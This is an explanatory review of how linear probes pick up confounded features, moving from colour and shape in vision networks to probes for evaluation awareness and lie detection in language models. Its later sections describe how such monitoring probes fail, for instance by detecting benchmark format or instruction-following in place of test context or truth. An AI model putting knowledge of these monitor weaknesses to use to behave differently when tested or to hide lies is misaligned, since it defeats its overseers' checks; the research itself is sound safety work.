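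This result best supports the figure-ground account, since units that detect a coloured outline would respond to colour and form together. The evidence is still indirect, because Taylor and Xu did not test whether the network used colour to find outlines, and other computations could also mix the two properties. This mixing means that a colour probe trained on one set of shapes may do worse on others.

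### Object colour and background colour in current encoders

The networks so far were nearly all convolutional. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) studied eleven vision transformers used as encoders. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. Human annotators had labelled each natural image with the colour of its main object and the colour of its background. For each encoder, Igali and Shamoi trained one linear probe to predict the object's colour and another to predict the background's, with eleven possible colours for each. They then subtracted the background probe's accuracy from the object probe's, using 7,744 images.

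| Training of the encoder | Object-colour accuracy minus background-colour accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching images with text | +0.12 to +0.14 |
| Class labels, or self-distillation (learning to match another copy of the network) | +0.07 to +0.11 |
| Reconstructing hidden parts of the image (masked autoencoders) | 0.00 to +0.02 |

An encoder can favour the object's colour only if it has separated the object from the background to some degree. The positive gaps therefore suggest that most of these encoders have done so, but they do not show that colour helped. An encoder could find the object by other means and then retain its colour because it is useful. Training with text would encourage this, since captions often mention objects' colours.

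The near-zero gap for masked autoencoders is also hard to interpret. Igali and Shamoi averaged these encoders' activations over the whole image, which gives a large background a lot of weight, but used a single summary vector for the encoders trained on class labels. This choice may explain part of the difference in gaps. The encoders also differ in training data and size, and Igali and Shamoi claim only an association between the type of training and the gap. They included no untrained encoder, so we can't tell from the gaps how much of the preference for object colour came from training.

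### The nearest test in a network trained on shape

In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) trained a small convolutional network to name shapes and then looked at its filters. The images showed coloured polygons on a white background. The colours were assigned at random, so they did not predict the shape. Texture had a separate fourth channel.

Before training, the network's activations were most similar for objects of the same colour in 42% of trials and for objects of the same shape in 38%. Training on only six examples of each of eight shapes raised the figure for shape to 75%. In a network trained on a larger set, the five first-layer filters looked identical across the red, green and blue channels. When Feinman and Lake trained the same architecture to name colours instead, the filters differed between channels.

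The shape network apparently could no longer compare channels, possibly because the background was white. White has the highest possible value in all three channels, so any other colour lowers their sum. A filter that weights the channels equally can therefore detect an object of any other colour, though it responds only weakly to very pale ones. Under the figure-ground account, then, the network would not need to compare channels on this background.

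The result also shows that carry-over is not automatic. Random filters start with different weights for each channel, but these differences had disappeared by the end of training. Feinman and Lake's penalty on the squared weights probably contributed, because for any given sum of the three channel weights, the penalty is smallest when they are equal. The researchers didn't train a colour probe on the shape network, but one might have partly succeeded, since even filters with equal weights for each channel respond differently to yellow and navy blue.

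In the opposite condition, the objects match the background in brightness and the network has to compare colour channels to detect them. No known experiment trains a network on shape under this condition and then probes it for colour, so the figure-ground account is plausible but untested.

Such an experiment would need a harder colour task than Trifeature's, which a probe could solve perfectly in some layers even before the network was trained. Twelve closely spaced hues, like those of Taylor and Xu, would be better. Brightness would also have to match both in human luminance and in a plain average of the colour channels, or the network could find the outlines with an equal-weight filter like those Feinman and Lake observed.

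## How a probe trained on shape comes to respond to colour

A shape probe learns to respond to colour most easily when shape and colour are correlated in its training examples. It can also respond to colour after training on a balanced set, if the two properties move the activations in similar directions. A model with two activations is enough to work out both cases exactly.

### Shape and colour correlated in the examples

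Let s now stand for the shape (+1 for a triangle, −1 for a square) and c for the colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue), with each value equally common. The correlation ρ is the average of s·c. In the earlier triangle collection, 90% of the images were red triangles or blue squares, so ρ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Suppose one activation carries shape and the other carries colour:

x_s = a·s + noise

x_c = b·c + noise

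The constants a and b set how strongly the layer represents each property. The two noise terms are independent and have variance σ². The probe's score is w_s·x_s + w_c·x_c, and least squares picks the weights that make the squared difference between this score and s as small as possible on average. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives two equations:

(a² + σ²)·w_s + abρ·w_c = a

abρ·w_s + (b² + σ²)·w_c = bρ

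The right-hand sides are the covariances of the two activations with shape. For the colour activation this is bρ, which is above zero whenever triangles tend to be red. The ratio of the weights is then

w_c / w_s = bρσ² / (a(b²(1 − ρ²) + σ²))

The ratio is zero if shape and colour are uncorrelated. It is also zero if there is no noise and the correlation is imperfect, because x_s then determines the shape exactly and colour adds no information. In every other case, colour helps the probe identify the shape when noise makes x_s ambiguous.

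If a = 1, b = 3, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, colour is three times as strong as shape, and the weights are proportional to 4.24 for shape and 2.4 for colour. Colour has the smaller weight but contributes more to the score because its signal is stronger. Without noise, the score is 4.24s + 7.2c, which is 11.44 for a red triangle and −2.96 for a blue one. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 4.87, so the probe correctly classifies 99% of the matching images (red triangles and blue squares) but only 27% of the mismatched ones.

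The probe scores 92% on held-out data of the same kind, where nine in ten images match (red triangles or blue squares). On a balanced set, it gets shape right only 63% of the time, but its answers follow colour 86% of the time, with "triangle" for red and "square" for blue. A probe trained on balanced data ignores colour and gets shape right 84% of the time. It would also score 84% on the original collection, so anyone choosing between the two probes by held-out accuracy there would choose the wrong one.

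With the same strengths and noise, the figures change with the correlation as follows:

| Correlation ρ in the training data | Held-out accuracy, same kind of data | Shape accuracy, balanced set | Shape accuracy, mismatched examples | Colour accuracy, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 80% | 66% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 63% | 27% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 51% | 3% | 99% |

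The accuracy that a researcher would normally report rises from row to row, while the probe gets worse at detecting shape.

The probe's response to colour also depends on how strongly the layer represents colour. If colour were only as strong as shape (b = 1), a probe trained at a correlation of 0.8 would get shape right 78% of the time on a balanced set and colour 64% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues' classifiers likewise relied on the more strongly represented feature.

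The exact figures depend on fitting the probe by least squares. Logistic regression gives colour somewhat less, but still substantial, weight in this example.

### Colour that the probe doesn't need

In this model the probe uses colour because colour makes it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can do this even when the activations reveal the shape perfectly.

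Their result is about max-margin classifiers. The margin of a linear classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, and a max-margin classifier has the boundary with the largest possible margin. Kumar and colleagues assume conditions that ought to favour a clean probe:

- The activations are frozen and fall into two separate groups, one that depends only on the target concept and one that depends only on the correlated property.
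- The first group alone separates the two classes perfectly with a linear boundary.
- The activations are centred on zero, so the probe needs no added constant.

They then consider the training examples nearest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only the first group. If the correlated property also separates these few examples by class, the max-margin probe trained on all the activations gives that property some weight.

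A small example shows why. Suppose the training set contains four kinds of image, all equally common and without noise:

| Image | Shape activation | Colour activation |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 1 | 2 |
| Blue triangle | 4 | −2 |
| Blue square | −1 | −2 |
| Red square | −4 | 2 |

The shape activation alone classifies every image correctly, with a margin of 1. The examples nearest the decision boundary are the red triangles and blue squares, which colour also separates. If the probe instead uses weights of 0.8 for shape and 0.6 for colour, a red triangle scores 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 and a blue triangle scores 3.2 − 1.2 = 2. This doubles the margin and keeps the accuracy at 100%, so the max-margin probe uses colour.

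The two probes disagree on a new blue triangle whose shape is less distinct, with activations of 1 and −2. The shape-only probe classifies it correctly, but the max-margin probe scores it 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and classifies it as a square.

The proof follows the same idea. Start with the shape-only probe and tilt its weights towards colour by a small angle φ. The examples nearest to the boundary lose a fraction of their shape score proportional to φ², but gain a colour score proportional to φ. For a small enough tilt, the gain is larger than the loss. Other examples may lose more, but they start farther from the boundary. Kumar and colleagues also show that when a single activation carries the target concept, the condition on the nearest examples is necessary as well as sufficient. One indistinct blue triangle in the training set above would be enough to reduce the colour weight to zero.

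This makes the condition quite different from a correlation between labels. In the table, shape doesn't predict colour, and the set is balanced by the usual definition, but all the blue triangles happen to be easy ones. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of imbalance a geometric skew. Counting the images in each combination won't reveal it.

The lemma's relevance to ordinary probes is less clear. Under mild conditions, logistic regression approaches the max-margin boundary on perfectly separable data, but only if training continues indefinitely, and researchers usually stop earlier and often penalise large weights. Real activations also rarely form two cleanly separated groups. Finally, the lemma shows only that the colour weight is not zero, and the weight may be too small to change any of the probe's answers.

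### Detecting a concept that is absent

Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments that don't depend on these assumptions. In one, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The sentence pairs came from MultiNLI, a standard dataset in which contradictions often contain negation words such as "no", "never" and "nothing". The researchers trained the model only on examples without these words, so detecting them didn't help with the task during training.

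They then froze the network and trained a linear probe to detect negation words. They varied κ, the share of examples that are either contradictions with a negation word or non-contradictions without one, so that the two labels agree. When both labels are evenly split, κ = (1 + ρ)/2, so a κ of 0.9 corresponds to the correlation of 0.8 used above. At κ = 0.5, where the labels are unrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, or chance. Accuracy rose with κ, presumably because the probe was detecting contradictions, which are correlated with negation words when κ is high.

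The result was the same with generated text. The network's task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the probe's was to detect long sentences, which the researchers made by adding the word "pad" ten times.

The argument depends on the concept being absent from the activations. Training a network on examples without negation words doesn't guarantee this, just as training on shape doesn't remove colour. Chance accuracy at κ = 0.5 is better evidence, although a probe could also score at chance because it was trained too briefly to find a weak signal. Even then, the rise in accuracy would need an explanation other than negation words, because changing κ changes only the probe's examples, not the network.

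In another experiment, the activations did represent the concept. The probe correctly detected it, with about 94.5% accuracy at κ = 0.5, but the higher accuracies at larger κ overstated how well the activations represented it.

To measure how far a classifier relies on a confound, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy of the probe on mismatched examples) / (accuracy of a clean probe on the same examples)|

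The clean probe is trained on examples in which the confound has only one value, for instance only red images. A spuriousness score of 0 means the probe does as well on mismatched examples as the clean probe does. A colour-only probe, which gets every mismatched example wrong, scores 1. The least-squares probe above classifies 27% of mismatched images correctly, compared with 84% for a clean probe, so its score is 0.68. In the detection experiments, the probe's score rose with κ.

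On the generated text, Kumar and colleagues could check the score against a more direct measure. They changed the length of a sentence and recorded how much the predicted probability of number words changed. The two measures correlated at 0.83 and 0.95 in two versions of the experiment. This is encouraging, but the p-value of 0.04 reported for the first correlation implies only about six data points, and the check used classifiers for the network's main task, not probes. The score also requires labels for the confound, so it can't detect one that nobody has thought of. Kumar and colleagues also argue that methods for removing a concept from activations fail when they rely on such probes.

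### Overlapping directions in balanced data

So far, shape and colour have had separate activations, but a real layer may mix them. For example, if colour helps a network find outlines, a unit that marks the object's area may respond slightly more strongly to red objects than to green ones, so its activation depends on both shape and colour. Taylor and Xu found that the later layers of trained networks combine colour with form, which makes it unlikely that every property has its own separate activations.

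Let u be the direction in which the activations move when the shape changes, and v the direction in which they move when the colour changes. Both have length 1, and

x = a·s·u + b·c·v + noise

The noise has variance σ² in every direction. As before, the strengths are a = 1 and b = 3, and σ = 1, but the two directions are 60 degrees apart instead of 90. The data are perfectly balanced.

The simplest probe uses the difference of means. A researcher subtracts the average activation for squares from the average for triangles and uses the result as the probe's weights. Since both groups contain equal numbers of red and blue objects, colour cancels out, leaving 2a·u, which points exactly along the shape direction.

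It is nevertheless a poor shape detector. To score a single image, the probe measures how far the activations extend along u, and colour contributes to that as well. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so the score is

u·x = s + 1.5c + noise

A red triangle scores 2.5 on average and a blue triangle −0.5. The probe identifies shape correctly 65% of the time and colour 84% of the time. Averaging removed colour from the weights, but each image the probe scores still has a colour.

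Least squares does better on the same data. Solving its equations gives weights proportional to

w = u − (b²·cos θ / (b² + σ²))·v = u − 0.45v

where θ is the angle between the directions. Subtracting part of the colour direction leaves a score of 0.775s + 0.15c, with noise of standard deviation 0.87. This probe gets shape right 81% of the time and colour 55%, close to chance. The remaining gap to the 84% of the earlier balanced probe is the price of the overlap, because the subtraction also removes some of the shape signal. At 30 degrees the price is much higher. Least squares then gets shape right 71% of the time, and the difference of means only 53%.

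Least squares can subtract colour only if colour varies in the training examples. If a researcher trains on red images alone, colour is a constant and the best weights are u, with a threshold that suits red objects. In the 60-degree example, that probe would classify 84% of red squares correctly but only 2% of blue triangles, or 43% of the mismatched examples overall. Kumar and colleagues train their clean probe this way. Their score is therefore hard to interpret when the directions overlap, because the clean probe it uses as a standard may itself fail when the colour changes.

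### Why the weights are not the concept's direction

The least-squares weights are better for detecting shape than the shape direction itself, from which they differ by about 27 degrees. To see what the extra part does, choose the two activations so that the first lies along u and the second at right angles to it:

| | What moves it, apart from noise | Least-squares weight | Covariance with the probe's score |
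|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | s + 1.5c | 0.775 | 1.775 |
| Second activation | 2.6c | −0.390 | 0 |

The second activation contains no information about shape in this balanced set, but its weight is half the size of the first one's. It measures colour, and the probe uses it to subtract most of the colour from the first activation. Someone who read the weights as a list of where the layer stores shape would wrongly conclude that this activation stores it.

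Stefan Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that decoders of brain recordings, which face the same problem as probes, can give weight to measurements unrelated to the quantity they predict. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study that uses their method, illustrates this with two measurements, one equal to the quantity of interest minus some noise and the other equal to the noise alone. Adding them gives a perfect prediction, so both have a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the quantity. In actual recordings, according to *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, decoders often give weight to sources without relevant signal because these help to cancel correlated noise.

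Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to turn the weights back into a pattern, which describes how the measurements change along with the decoded signal. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the formula as

A = Σ_x·W·Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Here W contains the weights, Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the measurements, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the decoder's output. For a single probe, each entry of the pattern is the covariance of an activation with the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. In the table, the covariances are 1.775 and 0, so the pattern's second entry is zero and the pattern points exactly along u.

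The correction works here because the examples are balanced. In the correlated collection, where shape and colour each had their own activation, the same calculation gives a pattern proportional to 1 for shape and 2.4 for colour. This pattern correctly describes how the activations differ between the triangles and squares in that collection, since most of the triangles are red. But it is even further from the shape direction than the original weights of 4.24 and 2.4. The transformation can undo the effect of noise cancelling on the weights, but it can't separate shape from something correlated with it in the data.

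For the same reason, the angle between two concept vectors is an unreliable guide to how a network arranges the concepts. In the correlated collection, the network's directions for shape and colour are orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0, but least-squares probes for the two properties give concept vectors with a similarity of 0.65. In the balanced example with overlapping directions, the directions have a similarity of 0.5, but the concept vectors have a similarity of −0.18, because each probe subtracts some of the other property.

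### Red and triangle in the Elements images

Cosine similarity between concept vectors is the main measure in an experiment on this very pair of properties. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, generated a dataset called Elements, whose images each contain four objects. In the version for this experiment, the objects come in three colours, four shapes and three textures. The researchers trained small convolutional networks to recognise combinations such as "striped triangles" or "blue triangles", and then trained probes for single properties such as "red". They did this for three datasets, each with its own network:

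| Dataset | Allowed combinations | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | All combinations, equally likely | No positive similarity |
| E2 | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Slightly positive |
| E3 | All red objects are triangles and all triangles are red | Almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept |

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector entangled if it also represents a concept other than the one in its label. Under their formal definition, a "triangle" vector is entangled with red only if every image in the red set scores higher on it than every image in the comparison set, which means an AUROC of 1. The correlated least-squares probe above detects colour better than shape, but its AUROC for colour on a balanced set is 0.94, so it would not count as entangled with colour. In practice, the researchers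 compared the distributions of scores. In E2 and E3, images of red objects tended to score higher on the "triangle" vector than random images did, and images of triangles tended to score higher on the "red" vector. In E1 there was no clear difference.

The increase from E1 to E3 may partly reflect a change in how the networks represent red and triangle, but the probes' training images changed along with the networks'. To train a "red" probe, Nicolson and colleagues used images with four red objects as positive examples and random images from the dataset as negative ones, and they included only combinations that the dataset allowed. In E3, the positive examples for both "red" and "triangle" are therefore images of four red triangles. Because the two probes have the same task, their vectors would match in any network, even one that kept shape and colour completely separate.

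In E2, the images for "red" again show only triangles, while the images for "triangle" also include green and blue ones. The labels now differ but are still correlated, so the probes' data could produce a moderate similarity without any overlap in the network. The experiment can't show how much of the similarity comes from the data and how much from the network, but probing each network with different images could. If the E1 network were probed with E2 images, any new similarity would have to come from the data. If the E2 network were probed with all combinations of shape and colour, including red squares, any remaining similarity would be evidence about the network, although red squares would be unfamiliar to it.

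Other results from Nicolson and colleagues show that the choice of images alone can change the similarity between concept vectors. They trained a network to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin and built concept vectors for features that dermatologists look for. When the negative examples were images without the feature, the vectors for opposite features were often the most similar of all. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and no positive similarity with anything else. This pattern disappeared when they used random images as negative examples and kept the network and positive examples the same. They suspect that the vectors for opposite features were similar because they shared a negative set. Accuracy was low with both kinds of negative examples (60–75% and 50–65%), so none of these vectors is a good detector.

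In a network trained on photographs from ImageNet, the vector for "sidewalk" was similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The researchers attributed the similarity with "hedge" to the probe's training images, in which many of the hedges stood beside a path or a road.

In the E1 results, the concept vectors for red, green and blue pointed away from each other, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the "red" vector also means "not blue" and "not green". They attribute this to the network's training, which they think favours opposed representations for mutually exclusive colours. The probe's examples could have the same effect, because an image of four red objects contains no blue or green, while a random image usually does. Balancing the examples can't remove this correlation, since an object has only one colour.

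The effect was weaker in a version with six colours, as expected from simple geometry. If k vectors are equally far apart and sum to zero, each pair has a cosine similarity of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues therefore doubt that similar groupings would appear in natural images, where concepts seldom divide into such clear groups.

They also examined the use of entangled vectors to explain a network's decisions. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, moves an image's activations a tiny step along a concept vector and checks whether the network's score for a class rises. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the class score rises. A TCAV score well above that of random vectors suggests that the concept counts in favour of the class.

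For the class "striped triangles", the E1 network had high TCAV scores across several layers only for the relevant concepts, "stripes" and "triangle". The E2 network also had high scores for "red", though colour is irrelevant to the class. Nicolson and colleagues consider the "red" scores misleading. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of these correctly, so they think it unlikely that the network used red. They attribute the high scores to the "red" vector pointing partly towards triangles.

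That explanation is plausible, but the perfect accuracy is weak evidence for it. In E2 every red object is a triangle, so a network that used red as additional evidence for a triangle would never make a mistake because of it. The correct answers for green and blue triangles show only that the network can recognise triangles without red. Testing whether red influences its decisions would require showing it a striped red square.

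## Probes for lying and for test awareness in language models

A researcher can list every property of an object in the Elements images and count how often two properties occur together, but nobody can make such a list for lying or for a language model's awareness that someone is testing it. A test prompt differs from an ordinary request in layout, length, tone and subject, and a lie differs from a true answer in more than being false. Mistakes also matter more here, because developers hope to use lie probes to monitor models in use, and probes for test awareness could help show whether a model's good behaviour in a safety test would continue outside it.

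### Test prompts and the format of benchmarks

Test awareness, which the literature usually calls evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to distinguish test prompts from those sent in ordinary use, or deployment. Much of the evidence that models represent this difference comes from linear probes. But Devbunova (2026) points out in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that the test prompts in such work usually come from benchmarks, which have a rigid format, such as a question with four lettered options, while the deployment prompts are chat messages. A probe could therefore separate the two by detecting the format.

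Devbunova therefore assembled prompts for all four combinations of context and format:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogues | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats |

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rewriting. The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova selected 1,076 messages that matched the questions in length.

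The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each prompt. A standard probe learned only from the usual contrast, benchmark questions against ShareGPT messages. A second probe learned from all four sets. These are the shares of prompts that each one classified as "evaluation" at layer 24:

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
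|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions follow the format in every column. On the mismatched examples, it classifies none of the MuTual lines and 5.5% of the rewritten messages correctly, close to the colour-only triangle probe's 0%. The other layers gave nearly the same figures.

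Devbunova also had ShareGPT messages rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. The standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so formal language alone does not trigger it. In a separate check, Devbunova removed answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in for some of the first batch of rewrites. The share of that batch that the probe classified as evaluation rose from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers had made the confound look weaker than it was.

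### What the repaired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four sets learned to recognise the context, but a probe that recognised the sources would score just as well. Each set comes from one source, so the source determines the label, and the test prompts were a random 20% of the same four sets.

It could do this with a simple weighted sum. Suppose the activations carry three properties, each 1 if present and 0 if absent: benchmark format (f), the style of MuTual's dialogues (m) and the style of DeepSeek-V3's rewrites (r). Take the score

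f + m − r − 0.5

This value is +0.5 for benchmark questions and MuTual lines, and −0.5 for ShareGPT messages and their rewrites. Every label is correct, although none of the three properties is related to being a test.

The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious. Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue and calls the set an approximation. A single line of conversation, without the benchmark's question about it, contains little to show that it comes from a test. The probe more likely recognised the style of MuTual's dialogues, or how short they are, since the length matching did not cover them.

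Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment. Researchers use these two collections of harmful requests to test models' safety. The formula predicts this classification, because the requests have none of the three properties and score −0.5. A probe for real test awareness might also classify them as deployment, since an actual user could send the same requests. But it would be strange if a model that recognised a test in a stray line of dialogue didn't recognise one in any of these standard benchmark prompts.

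None of this proves that the repaired probe recognises only sources. One could check this by replacing MuTual with a different dialogue benchmark at test time, or by having a different language model rewrite the test messages. Devbunova reports neither test, and claims only that the usual training examples can't isolate test awareness, not that models lack it.

### The same prompts on other models

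Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (June 2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave Devbunova's prompts to a larger range of open models and asked the models to classify them. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts. It recognised benchmark questions as evaluation, but it also classified nearly all the rewritten user messages as evaluation. The model's own answers therefore have the same weakness as the standard probe.

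Nayan and colleagues also trained probes for ten Gemma models on other prompts and tested them on Devbunova's. Each model's best layer had an AUROC between 0.631 and 0.752, but that layer was chosen from as many as 47 because it scored highest on Devbunova's prompts. The averages over all layers ranged from 0.459 to 0.601. Picking the best of so many near-chance results would produce some fairly high scores by luck.

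They nevertheless conclude that models have a representation of test context that does not depend on format. Their main evidence is a probe on Gemma 2 9B, trained on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them typical of tests and half of deployment. When they altered held-out questions in three ways, the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. But each alteration added the same text to every question, such as a demand for a particular output format, so any difference in wording between the test and deployment questions remained. A probe that relied on such a difference would still have told them apart.

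A causal experiment leaves the same doubt. Nayan and colleagues shifted Llama's activations along the direction that separates the two contexts, at three layers at once. The model's AUROC on chat transcripts fell from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random shift left it at 0.685. A shift in the opposite direction reduced AUROC to 0.601, but the random control lowered it almost as much, to 0.608. Even without this problem, the result would show only that the model uses some information along this direction, and that information could be benchmark format.

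Across the models, skill at classifying transcripts correlated only weakly with the score on Devbunova's prompts (a rank correlation of −0.18) and with the success of the probes (−0.11). Nayan and colleagues infer that the term "evaluation awareness" covers several different things. They may be right, but measures with scores near chance would correlate weakly even if they all tested the same ability.

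### Falsehoods told in character

Lie detection has the added difficulty of deciding what a model believes. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A language model can play a climate scientist and then a conspiracy theorist, so it isn't obvious whose beliefs count.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues stipulate what counts as a lie. They define a model's default belief as what it consistently answers as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. Any answer that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even one given in character, which other people would call acting. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a falsehood misinforms the user whatever the model's reason for producing it.

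They wrote prompts for 15 personas with false beliefs, among them a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Three language models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once truthfully as the assistant and once falsely as the persona, which gave 8,916 answers. The researchers then scored the answers in two ways:

- In the own-prompt test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. All false answers come after a persona prompt and all true ones after the assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt.
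- In the shared-prompt test, both answers follow the same persona prompt. The researchers insert the true answer there as if the model had given it in character.

They applied both tests to eight earlier kinds of linear probe, which differ mainly in their training examples. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, and later Lennart Bürger and colleagues, trained probes on plain true and false statements. Von Klinski and colleagues also tried a chat version of these. Andy Zou and colleagues compared activations after instructions to be honest with activations after instructions to be untruthful. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adapted this method. They also built one probe from stories in which a character has a motive to deceive, and another from the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier built a probe in the same way from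 answers to "Are you a helpful AI?"

Alan Cooney and colleagues followed each answer with the question "Did you lie?" and probed the activations at the model's reply. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used DolusChat, a set of nearly 130,000 honest and dishonest answers to the same prompts.

The table gives the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive examples. The last three columns are further tests, in which truth runs against another property:

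| Training examples | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Against likelihood | Against persona belief | Against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honesty instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honesty instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
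| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

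Most of the earlier probes look usable when each answer follows its own prompt. When both answers follow the same persona prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe's score falls from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranks the persona's falsehood as more honest than the truth. The inserted text does not explain the drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt.

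Among the earlier probes that started well, the DolusChat probe and the statement probe in chat form decline least. Both were trained on examples that use the same instructions for true and false answers. Probes trained on contrasting instructions could learn to recognise the instruction, which would raise their scores on the own-prompt test.

### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

A true answer after a persona prompt is unusual in other ways. It is less likely than the false one under the model's own probabilities, it contradicts what the persona believes, and it disobeys the instruction to play the persona. In ordinary data these properties tend to favour the truth. Among the answers in the own-prompt test, for instance, the true one was the more likely of the pair 83% of the time. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each property:

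- **Likelihood.** The model sees 16 rounds of a quiz in which false answers earn points and nearly all the answers given are false. By the next question, the false answer is always more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a number in square brackets. To the question of what 7 + 6 is, the true answer is (13), in the wrong brackets, and the false answer is [11].

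Every earlier probe does badly on at least one of these tests, and nearly all fail the compliance test. The DolusChat probe has an AUROC of 0.032 there, which means it rates the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth in about 97% of pairs. Only the "Are you being deceptive?" probe scores high, at 0.956, but it ranked true and false answers in reverse in the own-prompt test, and the same reversal probably explains its high score here.

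The training data for the earlier probes did little to separate truth from compliance. If a user asks for a fact and the training example gives a false statement, that statement is untrue and also fails to follow the request. The labels therefore fit either property, as in the triangle collection.

Von Klinski and colleagues changed this with one addition to the statement probe in chat form. A third of their training examples are true or false statements, a third are negated versions of such statements, and a third are questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one of these questions, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labeled "honest" and "No" is labeled "deceptive", although "No" is the obedient answer. In these examples, the models assigned the obedient answers over 99% of the combined probability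 of "Yes" and "No".

A probe that detected only obedience could label the first two thirds of the examples correctly but would get the last third wrong, for an accuracy of 67%. Truth and obedience are still correlated, since they agree in two examples out of three. But the data now contain many examples where only truth predicts the label, so when the layer represents truth clearly, the probe gains little from putting weight on obedience.

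Comparisons between versions of the probe show that most of the gain in the shared-prompt score came from reading activations at a different token, while the gain in the compliance score came from new training examples. The original statement probe read activations at the last token of the statement. Reading them at the marker that ends the model's turn raised the shared-prompt score from 0.607 to 0.898 but left the compliance score at 0.164. Putting the statements in chat form made little difference to either score. Adding examples with orders to answer wrongly raised the shared-prompt score to 0.975 and the compliance score to 1.000, even without the chemical symbols topic that was also added to the final probe.

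The perfect scores in the last three columns are less impressive than the 0.976, because the researchers designed the training examples with likelihood and compliance in mind, and an order to answer "No" resembles an order to use square brackets. The persona answers resemble the training examples much less. On Gemma 3 27B, however, the new probe's shared-prompt score was 0.900, below the DolusChat probe's 0.934, and for the Harry Potter wizard it was only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about well-known fictional worlds that facts about those worlds are entangled with facts about the real one.

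### A probe that passes all three tests

A probe's scores on the likelihood, persona belief and compliance tests often don't predict its score under a shared persona prompt, though they should if those three factors explained the failures there. On Llama, for example, the DolusChat probe has the worst compliance score in the table but the best shared-prompt score of the earlier probes. This may be because obeying a rule about brackets has little in common with staying in character.

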